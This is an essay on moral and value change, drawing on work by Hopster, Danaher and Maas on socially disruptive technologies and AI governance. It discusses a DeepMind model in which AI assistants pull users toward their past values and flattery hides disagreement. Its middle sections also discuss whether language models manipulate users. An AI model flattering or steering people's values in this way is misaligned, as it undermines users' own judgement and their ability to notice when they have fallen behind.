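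In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, Hopster and Danaher consider a similar problem. They ask what difference the prospect of further moral revolutions should make to people's moral outlook now. They distinguish eight responses in the philosophical literature and examine how each depends on judgements of certainty and uncertainty, whether it concerns action or belief, and which ethical and metaethical assumptions it needs. They do not defend any of the responses as correct.

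Danaher's 2022 blog post *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions (New Paper)* describes the role of certainty as one of the paper's key insights. For example, people who are certain that later generations will condemn factory farming have a strong reason to ask now what those generations will have understood, whereas people who think condemnation is only a realistic possibility might draw just a practical conclusion, such as not building a barn that takes forty years to pay for itself.

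In an earlier paper on axiological futurism, Danaher noted that people might study future values to get ahead of moral progress (moral accelerationism) or to protect the current moral paradigm (moral conservatism). An accelerationist who expected the idea of privacy to broaden would design the camera for the broader idea now, while a conservative would build in today's idea and make it hard to remove.

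Neither attitude follows from a forecast alone. The accelerationist has to show that the coming values are better, not just that people will hold them. Even if most people in twenty years approve of sharing footage with the police, that is no reason to start sharing it today. The conservative has to show that present values deserve protection, and confidence in them isn't enough, because earlier generations were just as confident that slavery was acceptable and that birth outside marriage was shameful.

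The joint paper therefore does not supply the standard of harm that Hopster's procedure lacks. But it suggests that engineers who call a value change risky should state the moral assumptions behind that judgement, because someone with different assumptions might welcome the same change.

Designers could also judge each change twice, once by the values people hold now and once by the values they would hold afterwards, though neither Hopster nor Danaher proposes this. A camera that ignores spatial privacy does badly by both sets of values, since some people already dislike being in view and more would dislike it later, so the lens cover is easy to justify. The two judgements conflict over sharing footage with the police, and the designer has no neutral way to choose between them. But a household can withdraw its consent to sharing more easily than a city can dismantle a permanent police feed,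 so accelerationists and conservatives who admit they could be wrong both have reason to prefer sharing that depends on household consent.

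## What this means for AI governance and value alignment

Hopster's 2022 paper is written for engineers and does not discuss AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on the goals and values people want them to have. According to Utrecht University's publication list, the paper appeared in a journal issue on designing for value change. Hopster has said more about AI elsewhere, mainly about how to govern it. Any lesson for alignment is an inference from his work, and he might not accept it.

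### Hopster's views on AI

Hopster worries that "intelligence" could displace other values. Many developers present AI as a general problem-solver and suggest that intelligence is enough to deal with poverty or climate change. In his view, this reduces many values to one. An AI system might find the cheapest way to cut emissions, for example, but people would still have to decide who should pay.

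He also argues that language models unsettle several related concepts at once. Philosophers have traditionally thought that manipulation requires intentions, so anyone who says that GPT-4 manipulates its users must either credit it with intentions or revise the concept of manipulation. The choice affects whether GPT-4 counts as an agent, can bear responsibility and can be the author of a text. Hopster leaves these questions open, but the answers could matter a great deal in practice, as the concept of brain death did for organ transplants.

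Hopster calls the European Union's AI Act a major step, but he considers legal compliance too low a standard for ethical behaviour. Laws also cannot stop a society from overrating intelligence. Beyond complying with the law, developers should ask who will be responsible when their systems cause harm and which new institutions society will need.

### Which technologies to examine first

In business studies, a disruptive technology is one that makes established companies and their products obsolete. Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, finds this idea of limited use for studying social and moral disruption. He proposes seven criteria for how disruptive a technology is:

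- depth: how far it affects deeply held values, beliefs, institutions and basic human capacities
- breadth: how many areas of society it affects
- ethical significance: how much it bears on the quality of society and the good life
- uncertainty: how unclear its effects are, and how unclear it is by what standards to judge them
- pace: how little time society has to prepare
- reversibility: how easily people can undo its effects
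- unequal effects: how differently it affects different groups and societies

The criteria help decide which technologies deserve ethical attention first, but not what to do about those technologies. A high score doesn't mean a technology is bad, since Hopster thinks disruption can be good.

In *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025) add an eighth criterion, a technology's positive or negative emotional impact, and propose using the list alongside the AI Act. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and imposes stricter rules on riskier uses. This approach works less well for gradual changes in norms and concepts, which people may not even agree are harmful. Marchiori and colleagues mostly want other responses to such changes, including public debate and new institutions.

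They illustrate the approach with scores for three uses of AI, which they describe as speculative. Social scoring, which the Act bans, scores as more disruptive than recruitment, which the Act treats as high-risk. The details need work. The scores for social scoring add up to nine, although there are eight criteria. The third use, assessment in higher education, is meant to show that a use without compulsory rules can still deserve attention, but the Act's Annex III lists AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk. The approach also has no rule for weighing the criteria against each other, so for now it is better suited to starting a discussion than to ranking technologies.

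Hopster has continued this work. *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* (Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren, 2026) offers a new definition of these technologies, with deepfakes, cultured meat and birth control among the examples. They want ethicists to consider both the difficulties people face during a disruption and its eventual outcome.

### The technology triad

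Hopster developed his most detailed account of AI governance with Matthijs Maas, who studies technology law. In *The technology triad* (2023), they first distinguish applying a rule from doubting it. Asking how the existing laws of war apply to an autonomous weapon is what they call a first-order problem. But if nobody can be held responsible for what the weapon does, people may doubt whether those laws still make sense for such weapons, which is a second-order disruption.

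Ethicists and lawyers both study such disruptions, but largely separately. Ethicists look at how technology and values shape each other, and tend to recommend better designs. They can miss the influence of law, even though it is harder to anticipate how a technology will change values when nobody knows which rules will apply to it. Lawyers look at how technology and law shape each other. They can find a gap in the law, but they can't determine what the law ought to protect through legal reasoning alone.

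The triad combines the two models, so that technology, values and law each influence the other two. An analyst first picks a second-order disruption, compares what ethicists and lawyers have said about it, and then looks for indirect effects that each group has missed. For instance, a technology may change values through the law, or the law through values.

Hopster and Maas use privacy as a historical example. Digital technology put pressure on the older idea of privacy as secrecy, and an ethicist who looked only at technology and values might have expected privacy to keep declining. They argue that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016, stalled this decline and moved the value towards another idea, the appropriate flow of information. On that idea, a patient can tell a doctor about an illness without giving up privacy, but the doctor violates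 the patient's privacy by selling the information to an insurer.

This is a plausible story, but Hopster and Maas offer it as a sketch and give no evidence of how Europeans understood privacy before and after 2016. It illustrates how a law could redirect a value change, but is weaker support for the claim that this law did. Still, analysts who want to know which value changes are realistic have reason to look at pending laws as well as new devices.

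Their second example is generative AI. If anyone can produce pictures in an artist's style, people may come to value creativity differently. Copyright and patent law rely on ideas of creativity and inventiveness, so legislators would then have to reconsider what those laws are for. Hopster and Maas recommend that the public and experts debate this question. The recommendation is sensible but general, and it leaves open what should happen when the debate ends in disagreement.

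### Alignment when values change

Hopster's account of value change creates a dilemma for alignment that he does not discuss. A system that keeps to today's values may resist later moral progress, just as an assistant with the outlook of a Dutch family doctor in 1950 would have discouraged people from using contraceptives. But a system that follows changing values will also follow harmful changes, and may help cause them, because an assistant that people consult every day can influence what they care about.

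Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when AI assistants keep old values. Their standard simulation has 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. Another point marks the values that would serve the person best under current social conditions, and it moves either gradually or in sudden jumps.

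Four things change a person's values in the model: chance, the average values of the people they know, experience of current conditions, and the assistant. The assistant keeps a record of what the person has valued and pulls them towards it. It updates this record with a delay, so the pull is always towards the past. Leaving out chance and other people gives two equations:

- d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)
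- d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Here *V* is the person's values, *M* the assistant's record and *E* the values that fit current conditions. The assistant's pull has strength α, the person learns from experience at speed *w*, and the assistant updates its record at speed λ.

If conditions change at a steady rate, the person ends up a fixed (1/*w*)(1 + α/λ) steps behind them. With the paper's default settings (*w* = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the delay is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. Raising α to 0.5 increases it to 120. If α stays at 0.1 and the assistant updates five times as fast, the delay falls to 24. For a given *w*, the delay therefore depends on how strong the pull is relative to the speed of updating.

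In Tomašev and colleagues' model, α measures how much the assistant influences its user. They call it "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard. An assistant could follow instructions faithfully and have little such influence, so the model does not show that alignment as such is harmful.

People in the model use their assistant as long as its record resembles their values. This leads to what the paper calls a trust trap, in which the person and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. At the default settings and a steady rate of change, people would use the assistant more than 99% of the time. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any remaining disagreement.

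The delay can also spread to institutions. If they adjust to people's values as fast as people learn from experience, then by the paper's formula, social conditions would change at half the pace that outside forces alone would produce, and at a third of that pace once everyone has an assistant with the default settings. The paper calls this double stagnation.

In the basic model, what the paper calls value lock-in is only a delay, because everyone eventually catches up if conditions stop changing. An extension of the model lets the developer give the assistant fixed values of its own. If the assistant gives these the same weight as the user's values, and the other settings stay at their defaults, a person who is not influenced by others settles halfway between what conditions favour and what the developer wrote, and stays there for as long as the developer's values stay the same. This seems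 closer to a real lock-in. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that set out how their models should behave, although they can revise them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant influences its user less and updates faster when the user has fallen behind. In their simulations, this lets users recover from a sudden change. But the method depends on how far behind the user is, which a real assistant could only estimate from indirect signs.

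A deeper limitation is that the model treats every change in conditions as one that people should adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for harmful changes, such as an erosion of human rights, where a strong attachment to older values could protect people. An adaptive assistant would weaken that attachment just when people needed it. The model can estimate how much people lose by holding on to old values, but not when they should hold on to them anyway. To decide that, someone has to judge which changes would be harmful, as Hopster's procedure requires.

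### Applying Hopster's procedure

An obvious risk is that widely used AI could lock in current values. Few people today would want to have been locked into the values of 1900, and lock-in now would similarly make moral mistakes last longer, including ones that nobody has noticed yet.

The DeepMind model supplies a possible mechanism for lock-in, and there is evidence for part of it. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This shows that AI can change people's minds, whereas lock-in requires it to keep them the same. The gender norms that outlasted the plough are a precedent for values persisting after conditions change. Slower moral change therefore seems realistic. Permanent lock-in is less likely, because it would probably take a few dominant systems with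 similar values that nobody could revise or replace.

An adaptable assistant would let users see, correct and delete its record of their values, and would give old entries less weight. Developers could review their documents on fixed dates, with public input. Public input has been tried in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, where members of the public helped write a model's principles. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions without doing worse on standard benchmarks. Some protections, such as a refusal to help take away people's rights, should be harder to change, and changing them should require approval from outside the company. This would create a little lock-in but help protect against harmful changes.

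The other candidate is Danaher's suggestion that a society's values depend on the kind of intelligence it relies on most. He arranges three kinds in a triangle. A society that relies on individual intelligence values self-determination and responsibility. One that relies on collective intelligence values solidarity and cohesion. In a society that relies on artificial intelligence, machines do all the important thinking, human intelligence loses its standing, and people care most about leisure, games and abundance. Danaher says real societies mix the three and calls the model overly simplistic.

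Hopster worries that people will admire intelligence too much, whereas people in Danaher's third society might hardly think about it because machines supply it.

It is less clear that this change would be harmful. Danaher does not condemn it, and many people would welcome more leisure. The stronger reason for concern is that it could be hard to reverse. If people stopped making difficult decisions, they might lose the skills they would need to check the machines or take over from them later.

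Hopster and Maas describe how such a shift could start. People who use a language model at work still get the blame for bad results, but they get less credit for good ones. As more jobs consist of supervising AI, people may find it harder to take pride in their work and may look elsewhere for what makes life worthwhile. Aristocrats are only a partial precedent, since many looked down on working for a living but kept political power and made their own decisions. A partial shift towards leisure is therefore realistic, but there is much less support for predicting a society that leaves all important thinking to machines.

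An easy precaution would be to keep people in practice at tasks that AI takes over. A hospital could have its doctors diagnose a share of cases without AI, and a public authority could regularly test whether its staff can take over from an automated system. Legislators could require this where failure would be dangerous. They could also set a date for reviewing the rule, because a permanent duty to do work by hand could itself lock in today's values.

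### How far ahead the method can look

Both candidates concern the coming decades. Danaher limits his triangle to that period, and the DeepMind model has a fixed population, so it does not cover one generation replacing the next. Hopster sets no time limit on his test, but it also works best over short periods, because a precedent supports a future change only if other things are equal. More of those other things will have changed the further ahead one looks.

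Support can fade quickly. Suppose a precedent depends on one social condition, which has a 10% chance of disappearing each decade. The condition has a 73% chance of lasting thirty years, but only about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand. Some mechanisms are more durable. People will probably always respond to incentives, for example, but we can infer little from that about what they will value.

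This matters for longtermists, who think improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks. Their plans often depend on what later generations will care about. Danaher complains that research on existential risk tends to assume that technology will change greatly but values will change little. Hopster's test suggests that nobody can correct this with a detailed forecast of values a thousand years from now.

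Longtermists could reply that lock-in would make the far future easier to predict, because we could infer a lot about later centuries from a fixed set of values. That is true, but someone would first have to show that the values could stay fixed. Some religions have survived for two thousand years, yet their followers have repeatedly changed their minds about what their faith requires. An AI system that copied its values exactly might do better, but none has done so over centuries. If our successors are artificial, even the evidence from human psychology that Danaher uses to limit the range of possible values may not apply to them.
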